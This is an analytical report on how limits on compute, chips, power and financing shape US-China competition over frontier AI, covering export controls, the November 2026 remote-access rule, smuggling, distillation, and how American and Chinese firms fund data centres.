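# How Limits on Compute and AI Spending Affect State Competition over Frontier Systems

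## What is limited, and what it would mean to concede

A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers build and run these systems on specialised chips in large data centres, and compute is the processing power those chips supply. The United States and China lead the contest at the frontier, and both governments treat it as a matter of national power, although companies do most of the building and much of the spending. The chips are scarce and the systems are very expensive, so either side can reach a limit on compute or spending. People who study the contest disagree about whether such a limit weakens a state's bargaining position and makes it more willing to give something up.

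China faced a version of this problem in late 2026. Since 2022 the United States has kept Nvidia's best chips out of China through export controls, rules that ban sales abroad or require a licence for them. Chinese developers responded by renting the same chips in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere, a practice known as remote access. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that data centres outside the United States would need a licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. *Jensen Huang is back*, in the Straits Times, cited an estimate by Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms.

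Compute was already tight. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, suspended new subscriptions in July, shortly after releasing its flagship model. DeepSeek, another leading lab, began limiting its chatbot in mid-November to free up chips for training, according to people quoted in the Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *Geopolitics of AI*, that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. A government with the smaller share can keep competing with fewer and worse chips, make a deal with its rival, or stop pursuing frontier systems and use its chips for something else. Which option looks best depends on which resource it is short of and what it wants from AI.

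### What the compute is for

During training, a model learns from data by adjusting its internal parameters, and larger training runs have so far tended to produce more capable models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold per year since 2010. By early 2025, the leading supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and used as much power as a medium-sized city. By comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

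Training the models that companies release accounts for a small part of their compute spending. Companies also use compute for research and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much research compute spending went to the final runs of released models. For two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, it compares the estimated cost of those runs with the research spending the labs disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For OpenAI, it uses an earlier estimate. Final runs made up an estimated 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went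 to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

This matters for a state that is behind, because if most of the cost of a frontier model is finding out what works, a follower who can see what worked should need to spend much less. It can read the leader's publications or train on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). Such a follower would be expected to devote a higher share to final runs, and MiniMax seems to fit. But Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence, which covers only three companies, inconclusive.

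A shortage of compute therefore need not show up in a country's best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to factory equipment: a firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or sell them widely. On this account, China's smaller supply of compute limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many users they can serve. DeepSeek's decision to ration its chatbot to leave more compute for training fits the analogy well. Flagship models are only partly protected from the shortage, though. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Hindustan Times that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of capacity.

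Governments can also change how AI chips are divided among users. Frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's share of operational compute was 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. A state willing to take chips from other users could in principle run a much larger frontier programme than its labs run now.

### Chips, money and power

Three different shortages tend to go under the name of "limits on AI", and they call for different remedies.

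A country's companies may be unable to get enough chips at any price. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, is in this position. Eastmoney's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026) reports that Tencent's capital expenditure in the first three quarters of 2026 was 166.1 billion yuan, close to the total of the previous three years, and that it plans to close some loss-making businesses to pay for more chips. Even so, its president told investors that the company had run into constraints on both renting and building capacity, and that the next version of its model would take longer.

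A buyer may also lack the money for chips that are for sale. China's smaller labs are closer to this position. The Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* describes DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as unprofitable companies that must keep releasing models to raise funds. A lack of chips can leave such labs short of money, because a lab that cannot train has nothing new to show investors. Loans can stall too. The Straits Times reported that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

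Finally, a country may have chips and money but too little electricity, or too few buildings with the cooling and connections that the chips need. China has comparatively plentiful energy, which can partly make up for poor chips. Huawei, its leading chip designer, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts, its capital cost at $6.4 billion, and its compute at about 81,000 H100-equivalents (the usual common unit, based on Nvidia's H100 chip). OpenAI got roughly twice as much compute per megawatt at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's figures for its total fleet.

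The size of a chip shortage also depends on whether one counts all the chips a country has or only those it adds each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, put the American advantage in total chips at about ten to one. For chips added in 2026, it cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of 31 to one without smuggling and ten to one with it. A government that has enough chips now but is adding few can expect to get weaker, which gives it a reason to settle early, while one that expects its own factories to catch up has a reason to wait. Rented compute is less secure than chips held at home because a foreign government can cut it off with a new rule.

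Much therefore depends on how long the shortage lasts. The bank UBS estimates that domestic firms could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. But China's total supply could still be small. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

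Some of these limits are soft, meaning a state can loosen them by borrowing, subsidy or command. Money is the obvious example. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes China's $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and the vouchers it gives firms for subsidised compute. High-bandwidth memory looks like a hard limit, one that no amount of state spending can move in the period that matters. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

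A chip shortage can limit a whole country while only delaying a single project. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could complete the initial training of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could theoretically do it in about five days. A developer that gets priority and is willing to wait can still finish the run. However, the experiments that come before it need the chips for many more months, and everyone else in the country has fewer chips in the meantime.

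China also imposed part of its limit on itself. Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a good chip though not the best, but Beijing in effect blocked the imports to push companies towards domestic alternatives. Beijing may no longer have that choice since the November rules, because Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. But Beijing turned down the chips during a shortage, so it evidently cared a great deal about not depending on them, and an offer of more chips may win fewer concessions than the size of the shortage would suggest.

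Whether a limit is soft also depends on who controls the spending. In the United States, it is mostly companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The American government can obstruct or encourage their spending, but it does not set the total. Chinese companies also spend heavily, with more direction from the state. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. State direction has drawbacks. RAND credits private firms with most of the growth in Chinese AI, and it found that the allocation of chips to companies was inefficient.

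### Three kinds of concession

To concede is to give up something of value in a dispute. A state in this contest could concede by accepting limits on its AI development, by trading some other good for chips, or by leaving the frontier race. A shortage can make a government more likely to make one of these concessions and less likely to make another.

A state's reservation value is what it expects to get without an agreement, and therefore the least it will accept in one. A chip shortage makes the state more willing to concede only to the extent that it lowers this value. Smuggling, distillation, domestic chips and patience all help keep the value from falling.

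The most direct response to a chip shortage is to trade another good for chips. In 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials. If he was right, the United States made a concession on chips because it needed those materials, even though it had far more compute than China.

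A state that is behind in AI has an obvious reason to refuse a freeze, which would lock in its rival's lead. In September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for a slower pace, the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) found Chinese officials and engineers who recognised the danger but meant to catch up first.

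If the gap is widening every year, the weaker country has a reasonable case for accepting a freeze that binds both countries, because carrying on would leave it worse off. This case will persuade it only if it agrees that the gap is widening and believes that the leader would stop. A government that expects good domestic chips in a few years will not agree that the gap is widening.

A company or country can leave the frontier without anyone's agreement, so it usually gets nothing in return. Leaving is also the most likely result of a shortage of money, because it only requires an end to spending. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* observes that a few years ago Britain and France could still hope to stay competitive in AI, and argues that America now has no peer competitor outside China. A country can also leave partially. Astral Codex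 Ten attributes to China a strategy of "fast follow", which means accepting models one or two years behind while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the Americans do.

### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

How much China would lose by making any of these concessions depends on whether its government is trying to reach the frontier at all. Researchers at RAND doubt that Beijing sees itself in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, although American debate often assumes such a race. Their report *Full Stack* describes a Chinese policy discussion about economic and industrial uses, with a target of a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 and more than $1 trillion of added value in other sectors. Chan (2026), the report's lead author, said in House committee testimony for the hearing *China's Campaign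 to Steal America's AI Edge* that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise found officials preoccupied with state control and wide adoption.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view. It cites a ministry meeting in June 2025 and the "AI+" plan of that August, which tied frontier models to industrial upgrading, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It argues that adoption and AGI support each other, so evidence that Beijing wants adoption does not show that it is indifferent to AGI. That is a fair point against the sceptics, but the evidence that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy is weaker. The paper also relies on a speech in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty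 and artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, the ultimate goal. Though good evidence of Alibaba's views, the speech is rather weak evidence of what the Party thinks.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports this warning, notes that Chinese lab leaders are talking about models that train their successors, and has the impression that the companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. But it makes it harder to argue that no one in Beijing is receptive to the idea of runaway AI.

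If RAND is right, Beijing would give up little it wanted by agreeing to a cap on the largest training runs, and pressure on its frontier labs would win fewer concessions. Access to chips would keep some bargaining value, because wide adoption takes a great deal of inference, but Chinese hardware compares best with Nvidia's at inference. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 is equivalent to three to five Huawei chips for serving users and eight to ten for training. If Jamestown is right, a cap would be among the largest concessions Beijing could make, and access to the best chips among the most valuable things it could receive. The companies' interests may also differ from the government's, since Alibaba could lose a great deal from a limit that did the Party very little harm.

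## Limits on computing power in the United States and China

The compute gap is the ratio between the AI computing power available to two countries. Published estimates for the United States and China vary from about 7:1 to 31:1, mostly because people count different things.

### Measuring the gap

The lowest ratio, 72% for the United States against about 10% for China, comes from Epoch AI's shares of all the compute supplied since 2022. Epoch AI bases these shares on customs records and estimates of domestic production, so they reflect where the chips ended up. The gap is widening on this measure. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, China received 18% of the world's AI chips but less than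 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates a ratio of about 16 to one by comparing the compute that the top labs in each country can use, including what Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the same ratio to the two countries as a whole, which is probably too broad. IFP's 31 to one ratio is a projection for newly added chips alone.

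Most of these counts use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates them by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

No one publishes a full list of who holds which chips. Epoch estimates holdings from what chip vendors tell investors, and fills the gaps with analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It runs a simulation that repeatedly draws the uncertain inputs at random, and publishes the median with a 90% range. Vendors record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips may not be in use until weeks or months later. Epoch assigns chips to their owner, so those that a Chinese firm rents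 from a foreign owner in Malaysia do not count as Chinese. It also leaves smuggled chips out of this dataset.

The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including both chips inside the country and those it can rent. Google alone held around 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

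A colleague at ChinaTalk then estimated the same total from demand, without seeing the first result. Serving all of China's AI workloads would take an estimated 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Deployed chips do useful work about 55% of the time, so 431,000 would have to be installed, and training adds about 128,000 more. The author then assumes that only 20% of all the chips in the country are working at any given moment, which brings the total to 2.8 million. The two results are close, but the second depends heavily on the 20% assumption. The author's range for that figure is 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

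H100-equivalents also leave out much of what affects a chip's performance in use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Agents keep very long texts in memory, so a chip's memory and its links to other chips matter as much as its arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch's model gives Nvidia's GB300 eight times the agent capacity of an H200. The article adds that the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput in a test with Kimi K3. Still, the newest Nvidia chips account for most of the world's agent capacity, and Chinese firms can get them only by renting or smuggling. A count in H100-equivalents therefore probably understates China's disadvantage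 in running agents.

### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese companies use domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. IFP estimates that chips rented abroad supply nearly a quarter of these companies' computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. That leaves about 55% for domestic chips and legal imports together. Hutong Research's estimate of the share from overseas data centres is higher, at roughly 30%.

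ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of China's compute that comes from remote access fell from more than a third in April to a fifth by November, based on a new model. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the compute China rents remotely at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If that is a fifth, China's total would be about 6 million, more than double ChinaTalk's earlier count. Much of the disagreement over shares may therefore come from different estimates of the total.

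A share of a fifth or a quarter also understates how much rented compute matters at the frontier, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than domestic ones and include Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models is rented. Three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch has linked to Chinese tenants. Before the November rule, IFP expected rented compute to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, The Straits Times reported.

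Smuggling is the hardest channel to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute at the time, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

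Legal imports used to be China's largest source of AI chips, and Hutong puts Nvidia's share of the market at 55% in 2025. Restrictions by both governments have since reduced these imports, although Washington eased its licensing policy for the H200 in January. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects domestic suppliers to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year, a level UBS does not expect for AI processors until 2028. A domestic share that high is compatible with a severe shortage, because the share rises whenever imports stop.

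### Why domestic supply grows slowly

Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites IFP estimates that Huawei's output this year will have the computing power of only 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's best chips are also individually weaker than Nvidia's, and IFP noted that the company does not plan to make a chip that matches Nvidia's H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

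Several bottlenecks limit China's chip production, and easing one soon exposes the next. Huawei's processors come from SMIC, a state-backed foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs). SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers like DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC also cannot make the most advanced chips, largely because export controls keep the best chip-making tools out of China. Older tools can partly substitute, but they need more steps to draw fine features. Each extra step takes machine time and can introduce defects, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work).

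Each finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, China's main hope for producing it domestically, has begun making HBM3, a generation that South Korean suppliers first shipped in 2022. Only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable. If it fixed its manufacturing problems, the same production line could in principle yield several times as much usable memory, so supply could improve suddenly. China's limited access to chipmaking tools is harder to fix, and a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to further restrict tool exports to China.

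Some chips considered Chinese-made also depend on foreign factories. In *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, a rebuttal of Jensen Huang, ChinaTalk observed that much of Huawei's production still used a stockpile of processor dies that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made before controls tightened.

### The November rule

Before November, the law treated buying chips and renting them differently. Guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), restated that advanced chips for any company headquartered in China needed a licence, wherever the chips were going. But renting time on someone else's chips did not count as an export. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would change the definition of an export.

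The rule that BIS announced on 16 November restricts rentals of computing power by controlling the supply of chips. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. The threshold is low enough to cover large inference services as well as frontier training. The rule treats a client as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, and it also applies to intermediaries that knowingly serve such clients. BIS treats a data centre that does not answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation.

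The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres already serving Chinese clients above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS guidance of 1 December gave 17 February 2027 as the date by which some existing operators need permission to continue. BIS will review requests case by case and has not said what factors it will consider, so nobody outside the agency knows how many it will approve.

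The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. BIS also ended a self-certification route that let foundries make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to Chinese customers as a result, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. This change could affect China's supposedly domestic chip supply.

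The rule has some large gaps. It exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show a user. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS reads the exemption generously, much of the data-centre activity in Johor could continue. The rule also does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, although Commerce may amend that. Carnegie had warned that restricting only foreign rentals would push Chinese firms towards renting compute in the United States.

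ChinaTalk modelled how much later China's compute in large clusters would reach a given level because of the rule. Every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to this delay by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay China by between five and six months. About half the spread in ChinaTalk's results comes from differences in how much the rule stops in practice.

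### Effects on Chinese developers

In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle called off a plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, after American officials raised concerns. Two companies that build servers around Nvidia chips have since suspended deliveries to South-East Asia, an analyst told The Straits Times. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in the region, which would have added about as much compute as China rents in total, but BIS returned the applications without action.

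Among the developers, the clearest sign of delay so far is at Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Reuters reported on 26 November that the company had fallen behind schedule on its GLM-5.5 model, which had been expected that month. DeepSeek is training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips, and Alibaba has moved the next generation of its Qwen models to chips of its own design. It is unclear how much of this the rule caused. Moonshot had to apologise for limiting its users in October, before the rule existed, and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei for some time.

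The remaining effects are forecasts. A source told Reuters that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year in the worst case, in which it loses all its overseas compute. Tencent expects a delay to its next model. Alibaba's chief executive said that the company's compute deficit could worsen over the next two years and that it might scale back its long-term target for data centres.

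The large companies have some protection because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have reportedly stockpiled advanced Nvidia chips. Start-ups may have to rent computing power from them. A founder quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* said that firms building applications on other companies' models have felt very little effect because few of them train their own.

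### Substitutes for compute

Chinese labs have stayed fairly close to American ones despite their disadvantage in chips. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 their models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The true gap may be longer. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions the labs cannot see in advance.

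ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes IFP's estimate of how far China would lag the United States if compute alone determined the gap. IFP calculates a US lead of about 13 months from the 16-to-one compute ratio and the historical relation between compute and capability. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's published experiments, that distillation removes about 6.5 months of that lead, which leaves a lag close to the observed one.

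Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute before it, so the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 months over four doublings is about 3.25 months each. As a rough rule:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

Under this rule of thumb, a compute ratio of seven implies a lead of about nine months and a ratio of 31 implies about 16 months, so even large errors in counting chips change the estimated lead by only a few months. If Chinese labs lost a third of their usable compute overnight, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24 and the lead would grow by about two months. ChinaTalk's estimate of the regulation's effect is larger because it measures the delay in compute and includes rented capacity that China would otherwise have added by 2028. The rule of thumb assumes that the past relationship between compute and the lead will continue,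 which may not happen.

Distillation is powerful because American labs now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A follower can avoid much of that computation by training on the resulting models' outputs. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a larger model. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Moonshot denies that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation.

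The American labs are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese labs can still train on the code a model writes and most of the actions it takes, even when its reasoning is hidden. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and so has an interest in that policy, but the low end of its range is close to the lead IFP calculates without distillation.

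Chinese labs' best-known substitute for compute is better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three options for a lab with little compute. It can invent efficiency gains faster than its rivals, copy theirs, or use their models to make training data. Only the first would close the gap without help from the leader, but it is the least likely to work, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute, and the leader can adopt whatever a follower publishes. DeepSeek's innovations were real, but American labs benefited from them too.

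Huang has argued that China could connect four or ten times as many weaker chips. This works up to a point for a single cluster. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 rivals one of Nvidia's leading systems on some measures and costs $8 million. IFP calculated that Chinese labs could use H200s to build supercomputers comparable to the top American ones for roughly 50% more money. But connecting chips does not increase the total supply, so a country short of chips that builds one very large cluster takes them from its other labs and services, and the national compute gap stays the same.

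### Limits in the United States

American companies can buy the best chips, but they cannot get as many as they want or always switch them on. A leading AI chip needs processor dies from an advanced production line, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks all three, since a shortage of any one can limit chip production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain. The leading designers use the same few suppliers, so extra spending by one company partly takes chips from another or raises the price for everyone. The congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has recommended blocking chip exports to China that would divert manufacturing or AI capacity from the United States, which makes sense only if supply is tight at home.

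Electricity is a separate limit on computing power. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. At the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, a million H100-equivalents need about one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch. Newer chips use less power for the same work, but those shipments alone could still need well over a gigawatt.

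A large data centre also needs a grid connection, with substations and often new transmission lines, which can take years to build. Some developers install their own gas turbines instead, but this costs more and the suppliers have long backlogs. Counts based on chip sales include any American chips still waiting for power, so they may overstate how much computing power the United States can use at a given moment.

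Epoch estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year. At that pace, if new sites came online a year late, the United States would add only about 40% of the capacity it had planned for that year. It would still have far more compute than China. By the rough rule above, a shortage that halved the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 16 to eight would shorten the American lead by about three months.

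China also has less to bargain with because it can do little to ease the American limits. The United States can offer China chips, but China cannot build power lines in the United States, and the scarce memory comes mostly from South Korea. A crisis over Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced packaging takes place, would hurt both countries. Epoch calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply.

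### What runs short first

Evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that a compute limit reduces the number of users a country's labs can serve before it delays the country's best model. America's share of new compute rose sharply from 2024 to 2026, yet the best Chinese models did not fall further behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute that put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In the same period, Chinese labs were turning away subscribers. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Popularity explains some of that difference, and limited capacity may explain some too. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculates that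 100,000 H200s would in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month.

China's best models may be affected next. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, the refinement of a finished base model. The large initial training runs need big clusters of good chips, many of which Chinese labs were renting. Distillation and chip rental came under pressure in the same few months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap with American models could widen to nine months. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much of the change was due to the chip rule and how much to the American labs' defences against distillation. That matters for bargaining because the US government can offer to relax the rule, but the companies control their defences and have their own reasons to keep them.

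## Private capital and who can afford the frontier

Private companies provide most of the money for frontier AI, and the costs have outgrown what even the richest of them earn. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, to spend $800 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. In the year to June, the six had $644 billion of cash flow left after dividends, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. They have to raise the difference from investors and lenders, who may not always be willing to provide it.

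### How American companies pay

The big cloud companies, or hyperscalers, first use their own profits to pay for chips and data centres. Their free cash flow is the cash left from advertising, online shopping and software after running costs and this investment. For the five largest American hyperscalers, it fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group.

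They have made up the difference mostly by borrowing. They borrow mainly by issuing bonds, most of which run for more than five years, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Rhodium estimates that the five raised $163 billion of net debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Alphabet also announced an $85 billion share sale. A company can also sign a long lease on a data centre instead of buying one. Such leases usually stay out of its reported debt, but Moody's counts them as debt. NOWnews' *穆迪示警AI燒錢！科技巨頭明年豪砸1兆美元 走向「重資產時代」* reported that by July the six companies had promised $1.2 trillion in rent, more than $820 billion of it for data centres still under construction.

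Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no large advertising business to fund them, so they sell shares, first to venture capitalists and other private investors and later on the stock market. OpenAI raised $122 billion this way in March, according to Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*. These labs also earn money from subscribers and from businesses that pay by use, and they can get others to buy chips for them by promising future payments.

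Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors and lenders financed chips and data centres for Anthropic. Anthropic promised to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for five years. A company created for the deal borrows against that promise, buys the chips as they arrive and repays its lenders from Anthropic's rent. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest protected portion pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic's use, and Google guaranteed part of the rent.

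Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced this programme. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for August 2026, when Epoch published the study. But the evidence comes from one lab, whose revenue then grew about fivefold in a few months, and from suppliers who profit when the lab expands. Moody's calls the wider pattern circular because technology companies invest in the labs, which spend the money on those companies' chips and cloud services.

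### How Chinese companies pay

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also fund AI spending first from their profits, which come largely from shopping, advertising and entertainment. Chinese households have become more careful with money, so these businesses are a weaker source of cash than their American equivalents. The three companies' combined free cash flow fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026.

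Chinese tech companies hardly use bonds. According to 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), a Chinese business site's account of the Rhodium study, Chinese banks lend cheaply, ask for less disclosure than bond investors do, and like data centres as collateral. The median rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8% in 2025, while the five big American companies paid about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. ByteDance, whose spending is growing fastest, reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion offshore in September from about 30 banks.

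Independent labs cannot borrow like this because they own little that a bank could seize, so they sell shares instead. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Together with DeepSeek and Moonshot, they raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan, or about $27 billion, in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic raised three times as much in a single share sale in November. DeepSeek has long relied on its parent, a hedge fund that trades Chinese shares, so its funding also depends on the stock market.

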